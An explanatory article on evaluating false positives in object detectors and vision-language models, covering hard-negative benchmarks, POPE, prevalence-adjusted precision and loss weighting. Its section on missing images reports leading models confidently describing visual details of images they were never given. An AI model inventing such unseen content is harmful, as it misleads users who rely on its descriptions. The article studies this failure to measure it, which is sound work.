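(This DINO is a detector, unrelated to the self-taught networks of the same name in an earlier section.) Detectors with equal COCO scores can lose different amounts, and newer ones don't always lose less. The largest version of YOLOv5, from 2020, lost fewer points than the largest versions of YOLOv8, v9 and v10.

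AP depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, so a false box lowers it only if it ranks above some correct ones. YOLOv9-E's fall of 7.1 points therefore doesn't mean that it raised false alarms on 7.1% of the images. Suppose a detector finds all four dogs in a test set with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for an AP of 100. A false box at 0.5 changes nothing, and neither would thousands of such boxes on empty images. A false box at 0.85 lowers the precision from the second dog onwards and brings the AP down to about 85.

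The extra images lowered YOLOv9-E's score from 55.6 to 50.2 on a stricter version of AP that also rewards precise boxes. Most of this drop came from confident errors. When Liu and colleagues ignored all its boxes with confidence above 0.3 on those images, the score was 54.5.

The set can't be used to measure a false alarm rate for ordinary use either, because its images were selected based on Co-DETR's mistakes. At a threshold of 0.3, Co-DETR raises a false alarm on all 3,772 images by design, even if it would do so on only one ordinary photograph in a hundred. This selection also makes the set a poor basis for ranking Co-DETR against the other detectors. The set does show that detectors share weaknesses, since all the others also lost points on these images. To measure a false alarm rate, the tester needs object-free images drawn at random from the place where the system will work.

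The comparison includes no detectors newer than 2024. SAM 3, a 2025 model with a newer design, finds objects named in a text prompt. A separate component first estimates whether the named object is in the image, and the model's training included phrases for absent objects. The robot experiments below show that SAM 3 still reports finding objects that are absent, but those results aren't directly comparable with COCO-FP's because the images and scoring differ.

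### Naming a target that isn't there

Open-vocabulary detectors accept a text prompt. A negative example for them is an image paired with a prompt for an object that isn't in the image, so the prompt's wording is part of the test.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, tested four open-vocabulary detectors on 4,400 forest images without a person. Of these images, 4,220 showed belongings such as clothes, shoes or bags on the ground, and 180 showed only forest. The prompt listed "person" and five kinds of belongings. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, GLIP produced false person detections in every image, about 21 per image. OmDet-Turbo produced them in 43% of the images, GroundingDINO in 27% and OWLv2 in none.

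OWLv2's false alarm rate of zero looks better than it is because its confidences are generally low. At a threshold of 0.5, it found none of the people in the images that contained them. A false alarm rate means little without the recall at the same threshold, so a fair comparison would set each detector's threshold to reach the same recall.

Kim and colleagues also changed the prompt to "person" alone, and repeated the test after adapting each detector to forest images. The table counts false "person" boxes over the 4,400 images, with the adapted figures averaged over three training runs:

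| Detector | Original, "person" only | Original, full list | Adapted, "person" only | Adapted, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 89,942 | 91,457 | 27,913 | 3,172 |
| GroundingDINO | 3,977 | 1,467 | 5,172 | 301 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 | 2,642 | 3,790 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 0 | 0 | 216 | 216 |

The adapted GroundingDINO drew 17 times as many false boxes when the prompt named only a person as when it also included other names. Its average precision for people was almost the same with both prompts (64.7 and 64.3), so the usual score didn't reflect the difference. About 79% of the false boxes with the short prompt were on belongings. A plausible explanation is that the model labels a jacket "person" when the prompt contains no better label. This can't fully explain the effect, because most of the boxes that disappeared from the adapted GLIP's results with the longer prompt weren't on belongings.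 OWLv2 scores each name separately, so other names in the prompt don't affect its scores for "person".

Naming likely distractors doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues added the names of their 50 extra categories to the prompts of two open-vocabulary detectors. A version of YOLO-World not trained on COCO gained 0.7 points of AP50 on the combined set, while the larger Grounding DINO lost 4.1. In the forest study, adaptation had used the full list of names as the prompt, which may explain why the list helped so much more there. A tester should therefore use the prompts that operators will type, including short ones.

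The forest figures aren't rates for ordinary forest either, because 96% of the images contain belongings that somebody placed there. The images are also less varied than the same number of unrelated photos would be, because they are frames from at most 38 video sequences.

Detecting that an object is absent is harder for a robot that searches its stored images, because one query involves many images. Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026), in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, ran 100 queries in each of eight scanned apartments. About 30% of the queries named an object that wasn't there. Specificity is the share of these that the system answered with "not found", or 100% minus the FPR.

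| Method | Specificity | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Return the best match among the image captions | 0% | 66.7% |
| Language model chooses from five captions or rejects them all | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM 3 checks every stored image | 67.6% | 72.5% |
| SAM 3 checks the five images with the best captions | 92.5% | 63.8% |

The method that always returns something has a specificity of zero. The language model could report that an object was absent, but it worked from text and inferred what was likely to be there. For example, it may infer that there is dish soap from a caption that mentions a kitchen sink.

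Checking every image lowers specificity because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. As with the pattern tests, an error rate of p gives a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n of at least one error in n independent images. With 1,000 images, an error rate of only 0.04% per image produces a false alarm on about a third of the queries. By the same formula, five images would give a false alarm on 0.2% of queries, but the actual rate was 7.5%. The five images with the best captions are the most likely to show something similar, so they are harder negatives than the average stored image. A false positive rate per image therefore has to be reported with the number and kind of images checked for each decision.

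Paul and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot with 15 absent objects, and the best method made one mistake. The result is encouraging, but one error in 15 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%.

### Balanced yes-or-no questions

Vision-language models take an image and text and reply in text. A direct way to test them for false positives is to ask about objects that aren't in the image. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark for this called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). Every question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest.

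POPE chooses the absent objects in three ways. The random version takes any object that isn't in the image, the popular version takes objects that are common in the whole dataset, and the adversarial version takes objects that often appear with something in the image. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about skis in a snowboarding scene. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), POPE uses 500 images from each of three datasets, with three "yes" and three "no" questions per image for each version, for a total of 27,000 questions.

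The even split exposes a habit of answering "yes", because a model that always does so is only 50% accurate. POPE also reports the share of "yes" answers, which on a balanced test is the average of the recall and the FPR. Three invented models show why this is useful:

| Model | Recall | FPR | Accuracy | Precision | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
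| Leans towards "yes" | 95% | 35% | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| No lean | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The last two are equally accurate, but one wrongly answers "yes" about absent objects almost twice as often. A "yes" share near 50% doesn't prove a model is good, since random answers give the same share. The precision figures apply only when half the questions are about objects that are present, and they need correcting for any other mix.

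How the tester reads the answer can affect the test result. One method searches the reply for the word "yes" or "no". Another compares the scores the model computes for the two words as its next output. But models process text in units called tokens, and "Yes", "yes" and " yes" with a leading space can be separate tokens. A tester who checks only one may miss the answer the model would have given. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* warns that the choice of tokens can distort comparisons, and its survey couldn't establish which method the published baselines had used.

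The same approach works for attributes of objects, which *H-POPE* (2024) also tests. Its hardest negative questions use an attribute of something else in the picture. If a red car stands next to a blue van, "Is the van red?" is a good test of whether the model connects the colour to the right object.

Contamination affects questions as well as images. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) reports that a model answered "yes" to 45.5% of the questions about steel that were labelled "no". But 18 of the 20 objects behind these apparent errors did look metallic, and excluding the doubtful cases lowered the rate to 4.5%. The same check removed no errors for rubber, paper or leather.

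### Blank and missing images

A model that receives a question about an image but no image should reply that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions, such as one about the type of fracture in a chest X-ray, and sent them to models without any image. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions common in benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

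The same models could answer many benchmark questions without the images. Across six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. A small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat both the leading image models and the average radiologist on new questions from that benchmark. High accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the images.

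Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. In a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from blind guessing on questions with five options. This is probably because the filter keeps only questions that the models guess wrong from the text, which makes the score too low for the same reason that COCO-FP overstates false alarms. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend it only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

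A missing image is an extreme case. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models with related images, unrelated images, and blank or noise images, and found that they answered without relevant evidence at rates of 57% to 75%. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, kept each question fixed and changed only the image. Each of their 1,000 test questions comes with the correct image, an all-black image, a wrong image of the same kind (another chest X-ray, for example) and a wrong image of a different kind. The table gives the share of unsupported answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, before and after training it to decline:

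| Image with the question | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

After training, the model still answered almost a quarter of the questions that came with a look-alike image, so a test with only black images would have made the problem look solved. Training also raised the share of questions the model declined when given the correct image, from 2.6% to 14.8%. Any test of refusals needs questions with the correct image too, because a model that declines everything never gives an unsupported answer.

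Other language models judged the answers, and they flagged too many as unsupported. When Ahmed and colleagues had people check a sample, only about 60% of the answers flagged by the main judge, which had a description of the image, were really unsupported. The figure was 48% for a judge that had only the text of the reply, which isn't enough to distinguish an invented picture from a correct description of the wrong one.

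### Errors from the picture and errors from the wording

When a model answers "yes" to "Is the jacket leather?" for a denim jacket, the mistake may come from the picture, perhaps because the cloth is shiny. It may also come from the wording, because jackets in the training text were often leather. To separate the two, a tester can put the same question with a blank image, which gives the model the wording but no jacket. For a question whose correct answer is "no", there are four possible results:

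| Blank image | Real photograph | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Something in the photograph caused the error |
| Yes | Yes | The wording was enough, though the photograph may have contributed |
| Yes | No | The photograph corrected the effect of the wording |
| No | No | No error |

Zhang and colleagues (the 2026 study of attributes) used a finer version with 3,597 such questions about colours, materials and states. They tested three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", once with the photograph and once with a plain grey image. A positive difference means the model answers "yes".

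They found that the difference with the photograph predicted errors well (correlations of 0.76 to 0.84), whereas the difference with the grey image hardly did (0.07 to 0.18). They conclude that the visual signal explains these errors better than the wording does. However, the strong correlation proves little, because they define an error as a case in which the difference with the photograph isn't negative, so the two have to go together. That difference also includes the effect of the wording, and subtracting the grey-image result from it would give a fairer measure of the picture's contribution.

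The weak correlation for the grey image is more informative. If wording alone caused most of the errors, questions that favour "yes" with a grey image should produce many more errors with a photograph. Overall they didn't, though colour words with a stronger lean towards "yes" on grey images did have more false positives (a correlation of 0.42). For materials there was no relationship (0.03). The result covers only attributes, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that wording is harmless in general.

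The missing-image results don't contradict this. Without a picture, a model has only the wording to go on, so those tests show the effect of wording alone, which a photograph may override. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model without an image may answer straight from patterns in text, or may build an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answer from that. They could predict from a model's internal activity which of its replies resembled those it gave without an image, but they leave testing cause and effect to future work. Testing with a blank image can't distinguish the two processes, because both may produce the same reply.

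The control has to keep the wording of the questions identical. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A tester who adds such a sentence would underestimate how much the original wording reveals about the answers.

A model may have learned to answer "no" whenever it gets a grey or black frame. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained to decline, it almost never gave an unsupported answer about a black image but often did so about a wrong photograph of the same kind. A photograph from the same source without the object or attribute in question is therefore a useful second control. If the model answers "no" to the blank frame but "yes" to both photographs, the cause is probably something the photographs share, such as the type of scene, rather than a detail of the first one.

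## Weighting negatives in the test set

A test set without negatives can't measure false alarms on images that don't contain the object, as the dog example in the first section showed. A balanced test set, with as many negatives as positives, measures both recall and the FPR well, but its precision applies only where half the images show the object.

### From error rates to precision

Let π be the prevalence (the share of positives among all images) and TPR the recall. Out of N images, πN are positives, and the system finds πN·TPR of them. The other (1 − π)N are negatives, and the system wrongly accepts (1 − π)N·FPR of those. Dividing the first number of reports by the sum of both gives the precision, and N cancels out:

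precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Suppose a system has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 5%. On 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives it makes 950 correct reports and 50 false ones, so its precision is 95%. The table shows the same system at other prevalences, per 100,000 images:

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
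| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The system's error rates are the same in every row. At a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 negatives for each positive, so false positives can outnumber true positives even if the system wrongly reports only a small share of the negatives. For half the reports to be correct at that prevalence, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.96%.

### Reweighting a balanced test

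In *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, Brabec and Machlica (2018) explain why testers often can't copy the real mix. If one case in 10,000 is positive, a realistic test set needs about 10,000 labelled negatives for every positive. They suggest adjusting the counts instead. If p_test is the share of positives in the test set and p_real the share in use, then

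adjusted precision = (p_real/p_test)·TP / ((p_real/p_test)·TP + ((1 − p_real)/(1 − p_test))·FP)

For the balanced test above, with 1% positives in use, each true positive gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each false positive a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 950 true positives then count as 19 and the 50 false positives as 99, so the adjusted precision is 19/118, or 16%, as in the table. (These weights only change the measurement, whereas weights in the training loss change the model.)

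Each false positive now counts 99 times as much as a true positive, so chance errors in the measured FPR can change the adjusted precision a lot. With 50 false positives among 1,000 negatives, the true FPR could be from about 3.7% to 6.5%, which puts the adjusted precision between about 13% and 21%.

A count of zero false positives is especially misleading. If the system accepts none of the 1,000 negatives, the adjusted precision is 100% at any prevalence, but by the 3/n rule the true FPR could still be as high as 0.3%. With a recall of 95%, precision could then be as low as 76% at a prevalence of 1%, and 24% at 0.1%. A test for a rare object therefore needs many more negatives than a balanced set of ordinary size contains.

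Brabec and Machlica recommend plotting the adjusted precision over a range of prevalences, which is useful when nobody knows the real one exactly.

### One detector on three pools

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, describe a case in which they could check nearly every report. Their detector didn't work on images. It searched the prices of S&P 500 futures, which track the US stock market, for sudden moves caused by economic announcements. Official records showed which announcements had really taken place. They ran the detector on three pools of candidate times:

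| Candidate times | Real announcements | Reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar (140) | 100% | 126 | 0 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month (200) | 82% | 122 | 11 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month (1,569) | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 18% |

The detector's precision averaged 0.96 over the first two pools but was only 0.18 in the third, so the average was a poor prediction. The detector was bad at rejecting negatives in both pools that contained them, accepting 11 of 36 in the second and 487 of about 1,400 in the third, roughly a third each time. The first pool contained no negatives, so any detector would have had perfect precision there.

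The cause was a programming error. The detector compared each two-minute price move with the typical size of a one-second move, but chance alone makes two-minute moves about 11 times as large. A threshold that looked strict therefore accepted 36% of ordinary price movements.

With this theoretical FPR, the formula gives a precision of 0.177 for the third pool, very close to the measured 0.183. The match is this close partly because Huang and colleagues took the recall from the same pool. Recall was 90% in the first pool and only about 66% in the third, so a forecast using the first pool's recall would have been further off.

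### Two image detectors with the same accuracy

The second 2026 case does involve images. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested systems that detect AI-generated pictures, so real photographs were the negatives. They used 1,000 real faces and 1,000 generated ones. AIDE-PROGAN is a single detector, while QUORUM combines its score with four others. Both were correct on 94.7% of the images, but they made different errors:

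| | AIDE-PROGAN | QUORUM |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| FPR | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| Precision in the balanced test | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 0.11 | 0.01 |

In the balanced test, QUORUM's higher recall made up for its false positives. But if one picture in 100 were AI-generated, almost nine in ten of the pictures QUORUM flagged would be false positives.

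The last two rows are calculated, not measured in use. AIDE-PROGAN's FPR is based on seven false positives, so its precision at 1% prevalence could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Singh and colleagues also discovered a serious flaw in the test set late on: the real and generated faces had gone through different JPEG compression, and the settings alone were enough to tell them apart. Both systems may have relied partly on this. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, neither did detectably better than chance. The calculation shows how much the difference in FPR matters, but neither precision figure should be used to predict results on other pictures.

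### When the negatives in use are harder

Reweighting changes the ratio of positives to negatives but not the images within each group. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) state in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* that this assumes the images of each class have the same distribution in the test as in use.

Suppose the system with a 5% FPR is deployed where one negative in five is a look-alike, and it accepts 30% of those. Its overall FPR becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. At a prevalence of 1%, precision is then about 9% instead of the predicted 16%. Easier negatives would lower the FPR and raise precision.

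Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues measured such a failure in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026). Their classifier searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the ocean's surface and leave bands of rough and smooth water above. About one image in 20 shows such a wave. Experts check what the classifier finds.

An older version of the classifier had a precision of 0.794 on a balanced basis and 0.192 in operation. Both figures come from expert-reviewed images, with the same threshold and almost the same recall, so the difference in prevalence explains nearly all of the gap.

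The researchers prepared a test set with 5% positives for the new version and used it only once. At a threshold they had chosen in advance, the classifier made 1,271 correct reports and 100 false ones, for a precision of 0.927 and an FPR of 0.34%. On 11,843 images that experts judged after the researchers had fixed the test set, the FPR at the same threshold was 1.0%, and precision at 5% prevalence fell to 0.81. Both calculations used the same prevalence, so the negatives among the expert-judged images must have been harder or otherwise different.

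In the first five weeks of use, precision was 79.4%, and recall was 67%, down from 83% in the test. The decline is larger than it appears from these figures, because about 19% of the reviewed images showed waves, and at the test set's error rates precision would have been 98%. The published counts imply a false positive rate of about 4%, nearly 12 times the rate in the test. Some of that increase probably comes from how the images were chosen, because reviewers mostly see those that the classifier scores highly. Even a test set with a realistic share of positives can therefore give results that are too optimistic if its negatives are too easy.

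### What each measure does as negatives are added

Besides average precision (AP), which the COCO results used, the comparison needs two more measures. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four cells of the table of results:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

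It is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that guesses.

The next table compares three test sets for an invented system, each with 1,000 positives. The first adds 1,000 negatives, and the second adds 99,000 of the same kind. The third adds the first set's 1,000 negatives plus 9,000 very easy negatives, such as black frames, which the system always rejects. For AP and AUROC, the example assumes that the scores of positives and ordinary negatives follow two bell curves of equal width.

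| Measure | 1,000 negatives | 99,000 of the same kind | 1,000 plus 9,000 easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| FPR | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| False alarms per image | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Precision | 95% | 16% | 95% |
| AP | 99% | 77% | 99% |
| AUROC | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| MCC | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Adding more negatives of the same kind to the test set leaves the FPR and AUROC unchanged but lowers precision, AP and MCC. Adding easy negatives makes the FPR and AUROC look better but doesn't change precision or AP. It is therefore hard to interpret a low FPR without knowing what kind of negatives were used, or a high precision without knowing how many there were.

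**False alarms per image** is the number of false reports divided by the number of all images. For object detectors, it counts an image with 20 false boxes 20 times, while the FPR counts it once. It also makes the workload easy to estimate, since a camera that records 10,000 frames a day at 0.05 false alarms per image produces 500 false alarms a day.

**AUROC** covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Brabec and Machlica point out that if a system is only useful with an FPR below 0.01%, then 99.99% of the area under the curve is irrelevant. A large rise in false alarms can also have little effect on AUROC. When the wave classifier's FPR tripled on the later images, its AUROC fell only from 0.993 to 0.987.

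Average precision (AP) depends mainly on the errors with the highest scores, as the extra COCO images from Liu and colleagues showed. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute many researchers' advice to prefer AP over AUROC whenever positives are rare. They proved that correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring scores improves AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but improves AP more near the top. AP suits a system whose users only look at the highest-scoring images. If misses are the greater worry, errors further down the ranking matter more, however rare the positives are.

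They also show that AP can favour groups with more positives. If a test set combines a busy crossing with a quiet country road, a developer who chooses models by AP may improve performance on the crossing at the expense of the road. In their experiments on real data, the effect was clearer when prevalence differed a lot between groups, and results were mixed otherwise.

**MCC** is useful for comparing systems on one test set, but not for comparing results across sets with different proportions of positives. Godau and colleagues give the example of a classifier with 80% recall and a 10% FPR. Its MCC is 0.70 on a balanced set and 0.56 when one case in ten is positive.

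*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the text-prompted model from the robot experiments, uses MCC to score whether the model correctly reports whether a named object is in the image. It counts only predictions with a confidence above 0.5, because AP doesn't measure how well a model's confidences work at a fixed threshold. The model's average MCC was 0.82 on a test set with 84% negatives and 0.76 on one with 94%. The lower score doesn't show that the model did worse on the second set, since a system with a recall of 85% and an FPR of 3% on both would score 0.82 and 0.72.

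Plain accuracy is the least helpful measure here. If 1% of examples are positive, a system that never reports a positive is 99% accurate. Brabec and Machlica cite a survey of 517 papers on unbalanced data, which found that 201 still used accuracy.

### Balanced or realistic?

The main argument for balanced sets is that they use labels efficiently. If a tester labels 10,000 random images at a prevalence of 1%, only about 100 are positives. If the measured recall is 95%, the true recall could then be anywhere from 89% to 98%. A balanced set of the same size has 5,000 positives, which reduces the uncertainty to less than one percentage point either way. Balanced sets also don't depend on the prevalence at one site, which may differ at the next site or in the next season.

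The argument for realistic test sets is that developers and users otherwise underestimate false alarms. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report on a competition to find early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that raises the risk of cancer in the gullet. They warn that doctors can tire of too many false alarms and start ignoring alarms. Eleven teams submitted systems. Several separated cancer from healthy tissue well overall, but most of them had low precision.

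The organisers simulated a test set with 1% positives using one with about 12% (3,232 images with cancer and 23,176 without). They kept all the negatives and drew a random sample of the positives small enough to leave 100 negatives for each positive. They did this 1,000 times and reported the median precision at 90% recall, with its range. At this ratio and recall, a system needs an FPR of 0.9% or less to reach 50% precision. This method gives about the same answer as the reweighting formula and also shows how much results vary when positives are scarce.

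Of these options, only a random sample from actual use contains the real negatives in their real proportions, including kinds nobody thought of. It's therefore the only one that can reveal a failure like the wave classifier's.

Reporting recall and FPR separately, at the threshold used in deployment and with the number of images behind each, serves both purposes. Readers can then calculate precision for the prevalence at their own site, which they can't do from a published precision alone. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that evaluations should hold up across a range of thresholds and prevalences. Pinelo and colleagues recommend publishing three sets of results: from a balanced test, at the expected prevalence and from actual use. The results from actual use are the most important, but they are available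 only after deployment.

The expected prevalence needs checking too. Pinelo and colleagues estimated it from images in the review queue, which were selected partly using the classifier's scores, and they treat the figure as provisional. Labelling a few thousand images drawn at random from the stream would give a more trustworthy estimate.

### Weighting kinds of negatives

The same idea applies within the negatives. If w_k is the share of kind k among all negatives in use, and FPR_k is the system's FPR on that kind, then the overall FPR is the sum of w_k·FPR_k over all kinds. Here is an invented example for a pedestrian detector:

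| Kind of negative | Share in use | FPR | False alarms per 10,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 90% | 0.5% | 45 |
| Pushchairs and coats without people | 9% | 5% | 45 |
| Shop-window dummies and statues | 1% | 40% | 40 |

The overall FPR is 130 in 10,000, or 1.3%. If the test set contained equal numbers of each kind of negative and the tester pooled them, the FPR would be 15.2%. At a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 95%, that would give a predicted precision of 6% instead of 42%. Too many hard negatives can therefore make a system look far worse than it is, and too many easy ones make it look better.

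The tester should include plenty of hard negatives, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten dummies and statues. The tester can then measure the FPR for each kind separately and apply the weights afterwards. Common kinds need the most images despite their low error rates, because the FPR for empty roads has a 90% weight in the total, and a small error in estimating it carries over almost fully.

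Weighting by frequency can hide a serious fault, just as averaging over pattern families can. If something covers the camera for one hour in a 720-hour month and the system reports a pedestrian in every black frame, the false alarm lasts the whole hour but raises the overall FPR by only about 0.14 percentage points.

Weighting by cost deals with this. Godau and colleagues recommend a measure called expected cost, which multiplies each kind of error by its frequency and its cost and adds up the results. With separate costs for each kind of negative, it becomes

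cost per image = π·(1 − TPR)·c_miss + (1 − π)·(sum of w_k·FPR_k·c_k)

where c_miss is the cost of missing a positive and c_k the cost of a false alarm on kind k. If braking hard on an empty road costs ten times as much as slowing down for a pushchair or a statue, the 45 false alarms on empty roads account for 84% of the false-alarm cost in the example. The developer should then work on those first, although the FPR is 80 times as high for dummies and statues.

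Costs also determine how much precision is enough. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) calculate when acting on a system's warnings about rare events saves money. If responding to a warning costs a twentieth of what the event costs, and the response always prevents the event, acting saves money at any precision above 5%. By that standard, a precision of 16% would be high enough if a guard only had to glance at a screen, but too low if every report stopped a train.

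How serious each kind of false positive is depends partly on judgement, and users will disagree about it. It's therefore best to publish the FPR for each kind of negative first and the weighted total second, so that readers can apply their own weights.

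## How the weight of negatives in training changes a model

A developer can increase the influence of negatives on a model by adding negative images to the training set, drawing the existing ones more often, or multiplying their loss by a weight. The loss is a number that training adjusts the model to reduce, and it is large when the output is far from the correct label. On average, drawing each negative four times as often has the same effect on the training steps as multiplying its loss by four. Only new images can add backgrounds that the training set lacked.

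Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, trained a network to find small drones in thermal video. They controlled the balance of positive and negative examples by sampling, so that half of the 32 frames in every batch showed a drone, regardless of the share in the recordings. Each batch included twelve pairs of frames, one with a drone and one without, and both frames in a pair came from the same video.

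### What a weight does to the output

For a yes-or-no output, the usual loss is cross-entropy. With a weight w on negatives, the loss for one image is

loss = −[y·ln(p) + w·(1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and p is the model's probability that the object is present. Suppose the model can't distinguish the images in a certain group, and a share q of them show the object. Its average loss on the group is

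−[q·ln(p) + w·(1 − q)·ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to p is zero, which means q/p = w·(1 − q)/(1 − p). Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = (1/w) · q/(1 − q)

The odds are a probability divided by its complement. In an ideally fitted model, the output's odds equal the true odds divided by w. If the true probability is 0.5 and w = 4, the odds fall from 1 to 1/4 and the output is 0.2. The output reaches 0.5 only when the true odds are 4, which is a probability of 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 therefore acts like a threshold of 0.8 on an unweighted model.

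| True probability | Output with w = 4 | Output with w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 10% | 3% | 53% |
| 50% | 20% | 91% |
| 80% | 50% | 98% |
| 95% | 83% | 99.5% |

Many developers weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, note that with unlimited data this optimises balanced accuracy, which for two classes is the average of the recall and the share of negatives correctly rejected. But if only 1% of the training images are positives, each positive gets 99 times the weight of a negative, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts every image whose true probability of being positive is above 1%. The model may therefore raise more false alarms than the developer expects.

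### Correcting for dropped negatives

Randomly dropping negatives has the same effect on an ideally fitted model as giving them a weight below 1. If the developer keeps a share r of them, the output odds are too high by a factor of 1/r, and the correction is

true probability = r·p / (r·p + 1 − p)

With a tenth of the negatives kept, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and an output of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.47. The correction can be much larger for a balanced training set. If one in 100 images in deployment shows the object, balancing means keeping only one negative in 99, and an output of 0.99 then corresponds to a true probability of 0.5.

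The formula works only if the developer dropped negatives at random. If the developer kept mostly difficult negatives, no single factor corrects the output for all images.

### When moving the threshold is enough

Dividing all the odds by the same number doesn't change the images' ranking. An ideally fitted model trained with w = 4 therefore accepts the same images at a threshold of 0.5 as one trained without weights accepts at 0.8. Moving the threshold is then the better choice, because it takes seconds and the developer can undo it.

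Son and colleagues trained on balanced batches and set the threshold afterwards. They ran each trained network on separate frames without a drone, recorded the highest score in each frame, and put the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, so about 5% of these frames still exceed it. They don't treat the scores as probabilities, so they don't need to correct them for the balanced batches. They warn that the false alarm rate may differ in new scenes.

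Moving the threshold can't always replace changing the weights. A model too simple to fit the true probabilities has to make errors, and the weights influence where it makes them. Giving one kind of negative more weight than another can also change the order of the scores, which a single threshold can't do. And if the training images contain no wet roads at night, moving the threshold won't teach the model what they look like.

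### Why the effect can fade in deep networks

A deep network can often fit every label in its training set, and the formula above predicts that weighting the negatives then has no effect. If the network treats the label of each training image as certain, q is 0 or 1, and p equals q for any w.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with convolutional networks that learned to distinguish cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After enough epochs, most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones in this respect. The networks still produced false positives on random noise, which they almost always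 classified as cats whatever the weights.

In simpler, linear networks, the final position of the boundary depends on the training examples closest to it, not on their weights, which helps to explain the fading. When the correct logit leads by a wide margin m, the loss is about e^(−m), so multiplying the loss by 256 is the same as subtracting ln(256), about 5.5, from m. Once the network fits all its training images, it can keep lowering the loss by making its logits larger, which widens the margins. A shift of 5.5 matters when the margins are around 10 but hardly matters when they are around 1,000.

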